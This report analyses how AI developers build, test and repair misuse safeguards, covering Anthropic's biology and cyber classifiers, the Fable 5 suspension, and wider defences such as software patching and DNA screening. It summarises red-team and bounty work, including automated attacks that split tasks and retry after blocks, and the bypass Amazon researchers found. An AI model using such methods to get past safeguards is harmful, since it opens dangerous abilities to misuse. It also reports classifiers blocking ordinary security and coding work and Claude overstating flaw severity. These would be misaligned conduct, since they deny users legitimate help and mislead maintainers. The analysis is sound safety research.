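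The complete system costs 3.5 per cent as much to run as the previous generation. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.38 per cent in early 2025, but the previous generation already refused only 0.073 per cent. Most of the fall in false alarms therefore came before the new design, whose main benefit was its lower cost.

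It also seems harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, including four that worked on every question. At that rate they would have found about four serious weaknesses this time, so the improvement is probably real but could partly be luck. But specialists outside the bounty programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

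In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong to more uses. Much of that work should be revising existing protections, although experts will still have to work out which uses to cover.

### Why refusal training was not enough

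Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that this training was part of the baseline for all its earlier models. The developer gives the model examples of good refusals or rewards it for refusing. This changes the model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to run a second model on every request.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from their first test against models with different safeguards. About 16 per cent of the attacks succeeded against a model without refusal training, and about 14 per cent against a model with it. An input classifier brought the figure down to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together to 0.5 per cent. All these rates are low because many attackers, trying to fool the classifiers, had reworded their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. The automated attacks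 did not have this problem, and 86 per cent of them succeeded against refusal training alone. According to Anthropic, by 2025 anyone could go online and find universal jailbreaks for most models.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given a time for repeating refusal training that can be compared with the times for classifiers. Computing probably accounts for little of that time. In 2023 Anthropic thought that someone with the model's weights could almost certainly undo refusal training for less than 1 per cent of the cost of training the model, and adding it is a similar kind of work. Testing is likely to take longer, because the developer has to check that the main model still writes and programs as well as before, rather than just test a classifier. This is a reason to save such changes for the next model. In the meantime, the developer can strengthen the standing instructions that the model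 receives with each conversation, as Anthropic planned to do when no patch was ready.

### Repairs take days, but the work around them is slow

In May 2025, Anthropic gave these times for changes to a working system:

| Job | Time |
|---|---|
| Train a new classifier against a known attack | 30–40 minutes |
| Test it | 1–2 hours |
| Put it into use | Sometimes days |
| Fix a weakness by adjusting the classifiers | Often 1–10 days |
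| Develop a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |

Anthropic tried the quick repair on about 16,000 prompts from its first human test, split into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on the earlier attacks, and Anthropic trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. A developer can close a gap in an afternoon and then need much longer to stop the new classifier from blocking biologists' questions.

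Nobody has published how long it took to reduce false alarms from the prototype's 44 per cent. The work is slow because the developer has to learn from real users which legitimate questions the classifier blocks. Anthropic planned to keep collecting users' complaints after the launch.

Threat assessment has to come first, because a developer can't write the constitution without knowing which kinds of help matter. Anthropic consulted the firm Deloitte and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and attended an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic concluded that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. OpenAI's research suggested the same, according to *Risky Business*, an account by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

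If that is right, fast repairs are a large part of the protection. A jailbreak that works for three days is of little use to somebody who needs help for two months. Anthropic expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each repair takes five days, new jailbreaks can appear no more than once every 50 days for the company to stay within one day in ten. Fast repairs matter much less if a short conversation is enough to help somebody build a weapon. Anthropic considered this unlikely but admitted that its protection would then be weaker.

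Expert testing is slow mainly because few people can do it. In 2023 Anthropic expected it to take at least "many dozens of hours" per topic, which a small team could manage in a week or two. But most people who are good at breaking models can't tell whether an answer about viruses is dangerous, and most biologists have never tried to break a model. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes pairing the two groups for the most sophisticated tests. A company that starts looking for testers only when its model is ready may find that the qualified ones are busy.

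### OpenAI's safeguards in mid-2025

OpenAI activated its own safeguards about two months after Anthropic. On 18 June 2025, it announced that it expected its next models to reach the "High" threshold in biology, at which a model could give meaningful help to novices trying to create biological or chemical threats. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) records the decision to treat the agent as High. Like Anthropic, the company acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that its model had crossed the threshold.

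OpenAI trained its models to refuse clearly harmful requests and to give only general answers to questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, leaving out the detailed steps and laboratory troubleshooting a novice would need. Separate monitoring systems scanned all traffic and blocked suspicious answers. They also sent conversations for automated review and, where necessary, human review. OpenAI could then suspend the account or, in extreme cases, tell the police.

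OpenAI began preparing the safeguards before it announced them, 29 days ahead of the launch. It had already run early versions on weaker models such as o3, which helped it improve its software and fix problems with human review. It said it had been tracking its models' abilities and reducing risks before launches for two years. That is close to Anthropic's 20 months, but it includes general safety work, and OpenAI has not said when it decided to build the biological safeguards.

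As AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out, the launch was the first time OpenAI relied on safeguards to argue that a model was safe. OpenAI could reuse these safeguards quickly. When it released GPT-5 three weeks later, it treated the main reasoning model as High capability too, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

### How long experts need to break the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own experts attack companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer one. The institute still found a way past the safeguards on every system it tested.

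Seven hours is much less than the 33 hours the fastest winner of Anthropic's public challenge needed. The two tests used different attackers and different questions, so the figures don't show which safeguards were stronger. The UK comparison also covers only two models. The time an expert needs may soon be a poor guide to real attacks, because Anthropic's automated attack system can now match the best people in its bounty programme.

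The differences between subjects are more useful for planning. Davies reported that getting past the safeguards took five hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies' work on one subject had not protected the others. More capable models weren't much harder to break either, as capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. A company therefore can't count on greater capability to make its next model safer, and has to start a separate project for each dangerous subject.

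### Stolen and openly released weights

None of this protects a model whose weights have leaked, because the classifiers are separate programs on the company's servers. The same is true of the linear probe, even though it reads the main model's internal numbers. A leaked model does keep its refusal training, which is stored in the weights, but that training is easy to remove.

A company that publishes its model's weights gives everybody the same freedom. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Their developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that users may be able to restore some of it by training the model further.

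In late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds for biology, classifiers on closed models can keep a new ability from most people for only that long, however well they work. Davies thinks the delay is still worthwhile, because it gives society time to prepare and lets companies give defenders the ability first.

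## Cyber misuse safeguards for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model that could break into software better than almost any human, but it lacked safeguards good enough for a public release. It gave the model to defenders first while it worked on the safeguards. Nine weeks later it released a public version, Claude Fable 5. The US government forced that version offline after three days, and it returned on 1 July with a revised classifier. Almost every public step has a date, which is rare for an AI safeguard, but Anthropic has published few dates for the engineering.

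### From restricted access to public release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic let 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others that maintain important software use it to find flaws in their own products. It did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic wrote that it would need safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it offered models this capable to everyone. It planned to try these safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

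That model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out the following week. Anthropic had experimented during training with ways to reduce its hacking ability, and launched it with software that automatically blocked high-risk cyber requests. Security professionals who needed the model for legitimate work could apply to a Cyber Verification Program. Anyone who got past the new safeguards would have access to a model less capable of hacking than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could learn from real traffic in the meantime.

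When the company launched Opus 4.8 in late May, it wrote that it was making "swift progress" on stronger safeguards (9to5Mac, 2026). In the month before the Fable launch, it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. In early June it widened Project Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. On 9 June it released one new model in two forms: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners, and Fable 5 for everyone else.

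The safeguards took at least nine weeks to prepare, counting from the announcement on 7 April to 9 June. The true figure is longer, because a safeguard that was running on Opus 4.7 in mid-April must have been in development before the announcement. Anthropic hasn't said when that work began. The design came from its biology classifiers, so the nine weeks went into adapting and strengthening a known method.

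### Passing risky requests to a weaker model

Hacking is harder to filter than weapons biology because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. Someone looking for a flaw in a program may want to fix it or exploit it. The model also often works as an agent that takes hundreds of steps by itself, and each step may look harmless.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the cyber safeguards follow the two-stage design of the newer biology classifiers, in which a probe screens all traffic and a full classifier checks whatever the probe flags. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in the training data because those would make widespread abuse possible.

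When the classifiers flag a request, most versions of Fable 5 hand it to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent. The handover therefore removes most of the dangerous skill, but a programmer whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer from a good model. False alarms therefore do less harm than they would if the system refused, so a developer can use a more sensitive classifier. The handover also saves time, because the weaker model is already in service.

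Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Someone who finds a small gap in the classifiers will usually get help only with requests in this margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this change carried "real costs" with customers.

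### What testers could get past

Before the launch, Anthropic and outside testers tried the safeguards in several ways:

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser | 410 runs | Classifiers flagged 407 |
| Automated attacker, short hacking tasks | Up to 400 turns a run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Public bounty, similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks |
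| Private bounty on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute, Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working attack on Firefox |

None of them found a universal jailbreak. But the first result is weak evidence about determined attackers, because it comes from a test of ability in which nobody tried to fool the classifiers. The system also took 27 turns on average to flag a run, and by then the model had often done some of the work.

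The automated attacker is a harder test because it could break a task into pieces and go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 73 per cent of the tasks on Opus 4.7, 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 and 5 per cent on Fable 5. The three models were released within eight weeks of each other, but the safeguards probably improved less in that time than the drop suggests. Anthropic deliberately lets Opus models do more of the work that could serve either attack or defence, so part of the drop probably comes from a stricter setting on Fable 5.

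The bounties were a weaker test of the safeguards, because participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and most of them attacked a stand-in for Fable 5. The UK institute's experts combined manual and automated methods and had a jailbreak for single questions within hours. They could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack in the time they had, and were still working on this when Fable 5 went on sale. The institute warned against comparing these times with those from its other tests, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks in a short testing window.

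Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It promised to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak. As with the biology classifiers, much of the protection was supposed to come from fixing weaknesses quickly.

### False alarms in exchange for speed

The safeguards activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. This figure also includes requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. It is an average over all users, most of whom have no reason to ask about hacking, and the share was evidently far higher for security professionals.

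Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, complained that Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, as TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported the day after the launch. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that just asking for secure code could get a user downgraded. He suspected a filter that mostly looked for keywords, but expected it to improve, according to AIChief. After about 20 hours of attacks, the testing firm 10a Labs had instead concluded that the classifiers recognised the pattern of an operation as its pieces came together. Both accounts could be accurate, since a classifier that takes context into account will still block a lot of innocent work if its threshold is low enough.

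Anthropic knew the safeguards would cause false alarms. Dianne Penn, a head of product there, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer false alarms over time (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Anthropic chose to ship the broad version of the safeguards rather than wait longer and test more.

At launch, Fable 5 gave people worse help with building leading AI models, without telling them. After an outcry, which *Behold Mythos!* describes, Anthropic switched within days to the same visible handover that it used for hacking. In a post that Willison quotes, its developer account explained that a hidden safeguard was quicker to ship. Users can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, "which takes time to get right". The company called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff".

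### Nineteen days offline

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 do some work on software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the order, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Restoring access took 19 days.

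The two sides gave different accounts of what led to the export controls. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull the model and had never before mentioned a national security threat. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken a request to fix the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, passing a government test before release did not protect Anthropic from a second review three days after launch.

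Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On Monday 15 June, talks at the Commerce Department ended without a deal. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that the department was willing to let Fable 5 return if Anthropic resolved its concerns, but that the company did not accept that the concerns were valid. On 26 June the government allowed a small group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

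Anthropic hasn't published the dates on which it started or finished the new classifier, so it is unclear how many of the 19 days were spent on engineering. In 2025 it wrote that fixing a weakness by adjusting the classifiers often took one to ten days. If the same was true here, at least nine days were spent on something else. The order of the models' return also suggests that engineering was not the main delay. Mythos 5 came back first, after 14 days, even though it has fewer cyber safeguards, so it is very unlikely to have been waiting for a better Fable classifier. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

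Review and engineering also overlapped, so dividing the days between them would be guesswork. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence with the government and Amazon, and it developed the new classifier with the government's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, then had to test the classifier. The "under three weeks" that Anthropic needed to improve its filter is best read as an upper limit on the engineering time, and probably a generous one.

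The government wanted more than a better classifier. DW reported that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the controls ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. S&P Global (2026) describes the whole period as roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. In July, it-daily's *False Positives* described programmers who triggered it because their files contained words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Anthropic had repaired the safeguard quickly by accepting more false alarms, as it had when it retrained its biology classifier in an experiment a year earlier.

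Some of the time was lost because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A government could still disagree with a score, but if companies and officials settled the method before the next incident, they would only have to argue about the facts.

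### Was the safeguard ready on 9 June?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction "was bypassed within days." Because the safeguard needed repair in its first week, it was arguably not yet in place. By that measure, preparation lasted until at least 1 July, 85 days after the April announcement rather than 63.

Anthropic replied that the reported technique had given nobody a new ability. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If the classifier had worked as intended, it would have passed the request to Opus 4.8, which could have found those flaws anyway.

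The company had an interest in this conclusion, but independent experts reached it too. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read a copy of the research that Anthropic provided, considered it ordinary defensive work that consisted of finding a bug, fixing it and testing the fix. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of others signed an open letter against the order. They also pointed out that Fable 5 was known for blocking too much.

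The same product was criticized both for blocking too little and for blocking too much, and both complaints were fair. The classifier had failed to stop something it was set to stop, but no one has shown that it let users access the hacking ability that made Mythos dangerous. Anyone who wants the classifier only to block that ability can reasonably say it was working on 9 June.

Still, Anthropic's reply covers only one weakness. The UK institute's results support the sceptics better, because its experts got answers to offensive questions within hours and were making progress on longer attacks when the model launched. No one had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, but Anthropic thinks somebody probably will eventually. The safeguard therefore also needs a reliable way to hear about weaknesses and fix them, and part of that was late. The company announced a team to watch the main reporting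 channels around the clock, and a new programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, only after the withdrawal.

### Staged access as a source of time

A company that controls access to its model can change when a safeguard is due. If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public in April, it would have needed strong cyber classifiers then, and they would have been nine weeks late. By starting with about 50 organisations, it postponed the deadline until June. It could also choose the new deadline, because only competition and lost sales forced it to release the model on a particular day.

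Staged access works only while the company keeps control of the weights. Someone who stole them could use the model before its public release, and a developer that publishes its weights can no longer limit the model to approved users. Staged access also keeps a useful tool from most defenders. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks told Help Net Security that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry.

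Other developers could match Anthropic's nine weeks only if they started from a similar position. Anthropic already had a classifier design, experience running one on live traffic, a weaker model to practise on and another to take over flagged requests. It could also move safety researchers and engineers from other projects at short notice. A company without these would first have to do much of the work that took Anthropic 20 months for biology.

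Anthropic needed more time to reduce the inconvenience its safeguards caused users. A later model, Opus 5, hands over cyber requests less often than Fable 5 did, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On 1 September, the company released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safeguards, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On 6 October, it opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access, which lets qualified security professionals use its most capable models with fewer blocks. That was 17 weeks after the launch of Fable 5, almost twice as long as the company had taken to go from the first announcement to a public release.

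Rivals may not give Anthropic as much time again. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), Schneier assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open models less than a year. The software around a model can narrow the gap further. A company in Prague used a smaller, cheaper model, directed by more elaborate software, to reproduce the few hacking results that outsiders could check. If Schneier is right, the nine weeks used up a large part of Anthropic's lead and reduced the danger only to the extent that defenders repaired their systems during them.

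## Software repair and biological defences outside AI companies

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Seven months later, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to the software's maintainers. Software repairs and defences against disease, such as vaccines and checks on DNA orders, still help if someone steals the model, gets past its safeguards or builds an equivalent. AI companies can't put any of these defences in place alone, because the work depends on volunteer programmers, DNA manufacturers, regulators and hospitals.

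### Finding, fixing and installing

Finding flaws is now the fast part of software repair. Anthropic reported that by 22 May, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use, and had 23,019 possible flaws to check. The number of possible flaws had risen to 37,966 by 2 November.

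Six outside firms then check whether the flaws are real by reproducing them, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers. By November they had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws, about one in six, and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls this human review "the rate limiting step".

In May, Anthropic wrote that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then, so the average probably leaves out the slowest cases. Companies that control their own code can be much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and business customers used a weaker Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

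AI can write fixes too, but not yet reliably for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two leading models six complex flaws to repair. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often closed only some of the routes, so a skilled engineer still has to check the result.

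A software fix protects people only after they install it. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days for the rest. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports a shorter median of 43 days, although organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those under attack. The two studies measure different things, and both use data from before the recent surge in AI-found flaws. Attackers were faster than either study's median, exploiting high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026, according to Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*.

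### What the November count measures

The figures of 217 and 4,866 come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of flaws it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes how Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck sorted the 7,349 entries:

| Status in the ledger on 2 November | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
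| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate of another finding | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity was harshly critical, pointing out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and marked only 15 more as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its numbers match the ledger.

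The ledger undercounts repairs, though. Anthropic's dashboard for the same day counts 629 fixes, because it includes those that maintainers released without replying to the report. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the ledger's 217 fixes are a subset of these. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had found 421 fixes on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, so the dashboard then gained 208 fixes while the ledger gained 15. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 Firefox repairs outnumber the fixes in the ledger.

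Many of the 4,866 reports were also recent. At least 2,770 entered the ledger after early September, when the equivalent figure was 2,096. By convention, maintainers get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and many of these reports were probably still within that period.

Anthropic did not respond to Poireault before publication, but it had given three reasons for the low number of fixes in May. Most reports were less than 90 days old, it had missed some fixes that maintainers made quietly, and maintainers were overloaded, so much so that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

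The first reason explains less now. On 22 May the dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, according to a copy posted by Openwall (2026). The 90 days had run out for all of those reports by 20 August. Even if all 629 fixes in November were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 40 per cent of them. Some of the reports have since turned out to be duplicates, which would raise the share a little.

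Overload looks like the better explanation. Between May and November, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day, while the number of fixes grew by only about three a day. At that rate of fixing, maintainers would need almost four years to work through the reports they already have. They probably won't need to fix every reported bug, since some are harmless and maintainers will decide to leave others alone.

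Anthropic now sends some reports without human review to get around its own bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes this option, which is available to projects that ask for it. Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November, 3,225 had skipped the outside firms. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 25 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

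Other projects have had a larger share of their reports fixed. The security firm Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs and 466 accepted fixes across 70 codebases. Cornelißen's own small project checks every finding and attaches proof before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 reports. That is encouraging, but producing 5,000 reports with the same care would be much harder.

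### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a virus from scratch needs its genetic material as well as instructions. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, though some now print it on a benchtop machine. *Screening* means the seller checks the order for dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is.

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, years before the government issued its first, voluntary guidance in 2010. DNA companies turned that guidance into industry standards, which they updated in 2017.

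The first attempt to require screening came from AI policy. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 led to the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) took six months to write and released on 29 April 2024. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids from companies that screen orders.

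Replacing the framework took three times as long. President Trump rescinded the AI order in January 2025, and on 5 May he ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to ask whether a new version existed. Legis1 (2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service couldn't tell either. The government published a national screening policy on 5 November 2026, 549 days after the May order.

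Screening is now mandatory for some purchases but not for the whole industry. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be fully in force around 11 October 2027. That is 17 years after the first guidance, four years after Biden's order and 29 months after Trump's.

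A company that sells DNA only to private customers still has no federal duty to screen orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap with bill text that already exists. One Senate bill, S.3741, would give the government a year after enactment to issue regulations, according to Congress Docket. If it became law in January 2027, the rules might not exist until January 2028, and companies would then need time to comply.

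A US law requiring DNA companies to screen orders has been delayed even though the industry supports one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support from both parties and from DNA companies, and names gridlock in Congress among the obstacles. Companies that already screen have a reason to want a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't. The advocacy group ARI (2026) says testers recently got several US companies to send fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without having to answer any questions.

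The new policy leaves other gaps. It covers only sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for sellers to keep records of orders, which would help investigators trace such a purchase afterwards. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. NIST also has to do much of the work quickly and without enough funding.

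Even supporters plan on a longer schedule than the government's. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for over 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### Vaccines, masks and disease monitoring

The covid-19 vaccines are the best-known case of a fast biological defence. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Large trials began in late July. Britain authorised the first of the new vaccines, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared.

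Designing the vaccine took two days, and testing it took most of the rest of the year. Manufacturers saved time by producing doses before they had the trial results, and governments took on much of the financial risk. Distribution took even longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Those 326 days also exclude years of earlier research on related coronaviruses and the mRNA method, which gave researchers a design to adapt. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut the time from genome to authorised vaccine to 100 days. That would be an activation time, since it assumes that researchers have already tested prototype vaccines for the main virus families and that factories are standing ready. A vaccine against a pathogen from an unfamiliar family would take longer.

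Masks need no new design, but a country can run out of them. The US government gave out about 85 million N95 respirators from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them. The stockpile held about 12 million in early 2020, when health officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion. 3M doubled its worldwide output to nearly 100 million a month within about two months, helped by spare capacity it had built after the SARS outbreak. At that rate, 3M would need almost three years to make 3.5 billion. A government can avoid the wait by buying masks early, but it has to keep replacing them as they expire.

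Disease monitoring also took longer to roll out than to invent. Laboratories were detecting the covid virus in sewage by spring 2020. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national sewage monitoring system that September and opened its data to the public in February 2022, when it had around 400 sites. That system tracked a virus whose genome scientists already knew. Detecting an unknown, engineered virus is harder and costs more, because the system has to sequence whatever is in the sample and identify anything abnormal.

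### Are a few weeks enough for software?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case. Defenders controlled important software and could repair it with a private version of the model, so a few weeks' head start "might have been all that defenders needed". But vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take a long time to put in place. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want governments to set up DNA screening, pathogen monitoring and stocks of protective equipment before a model with dangerous biological skills arrives. They think reviewing models before release will not be enough.

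Their examples are Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, and the argument holds up well for companies like these. Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws within weeks. Soon after Glasswing began, Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times as many fixes as usual. Both companies employ engineers who can change the code without asking anyone.

A few weeks would be enough to repair the best-run products, but not the software that most organisations have. Open-source software, which companies build into their own products, takes longer to repair. Seven months after the launch, Anthropic knew of fixes for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, and most of its candidate flaws were still awaiting review. Installation adds more time. If a maintainer writes a fix in two weeks and the typical user installs it 107 days later, half the users are still exposed after four months.

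Leicht and Phillips-Robins say only that if the response to Mythos works, quick patching will be the reason. They are right that biology is slower, though they give no figures. AI has sped up the first step in both fields, so finding a software flaw or designing a vaccine can now take days. After that, more engineers or better AI could shorten the queue of software fixes, and each fix immediately protects the people who install it. But a vaccine trial has to wait until enough volunteers have been exposed to the virus, and a factory has to be finished before its vaccines can protect anyone.

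### The adaptation buffer

The time defenders have to prepare depends on how quickly a dangerous capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period the *adaptation buffer*. It begins when a capability first appears in a leading model and ends when that capability is widely and cheaply available. During the buffer, society can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

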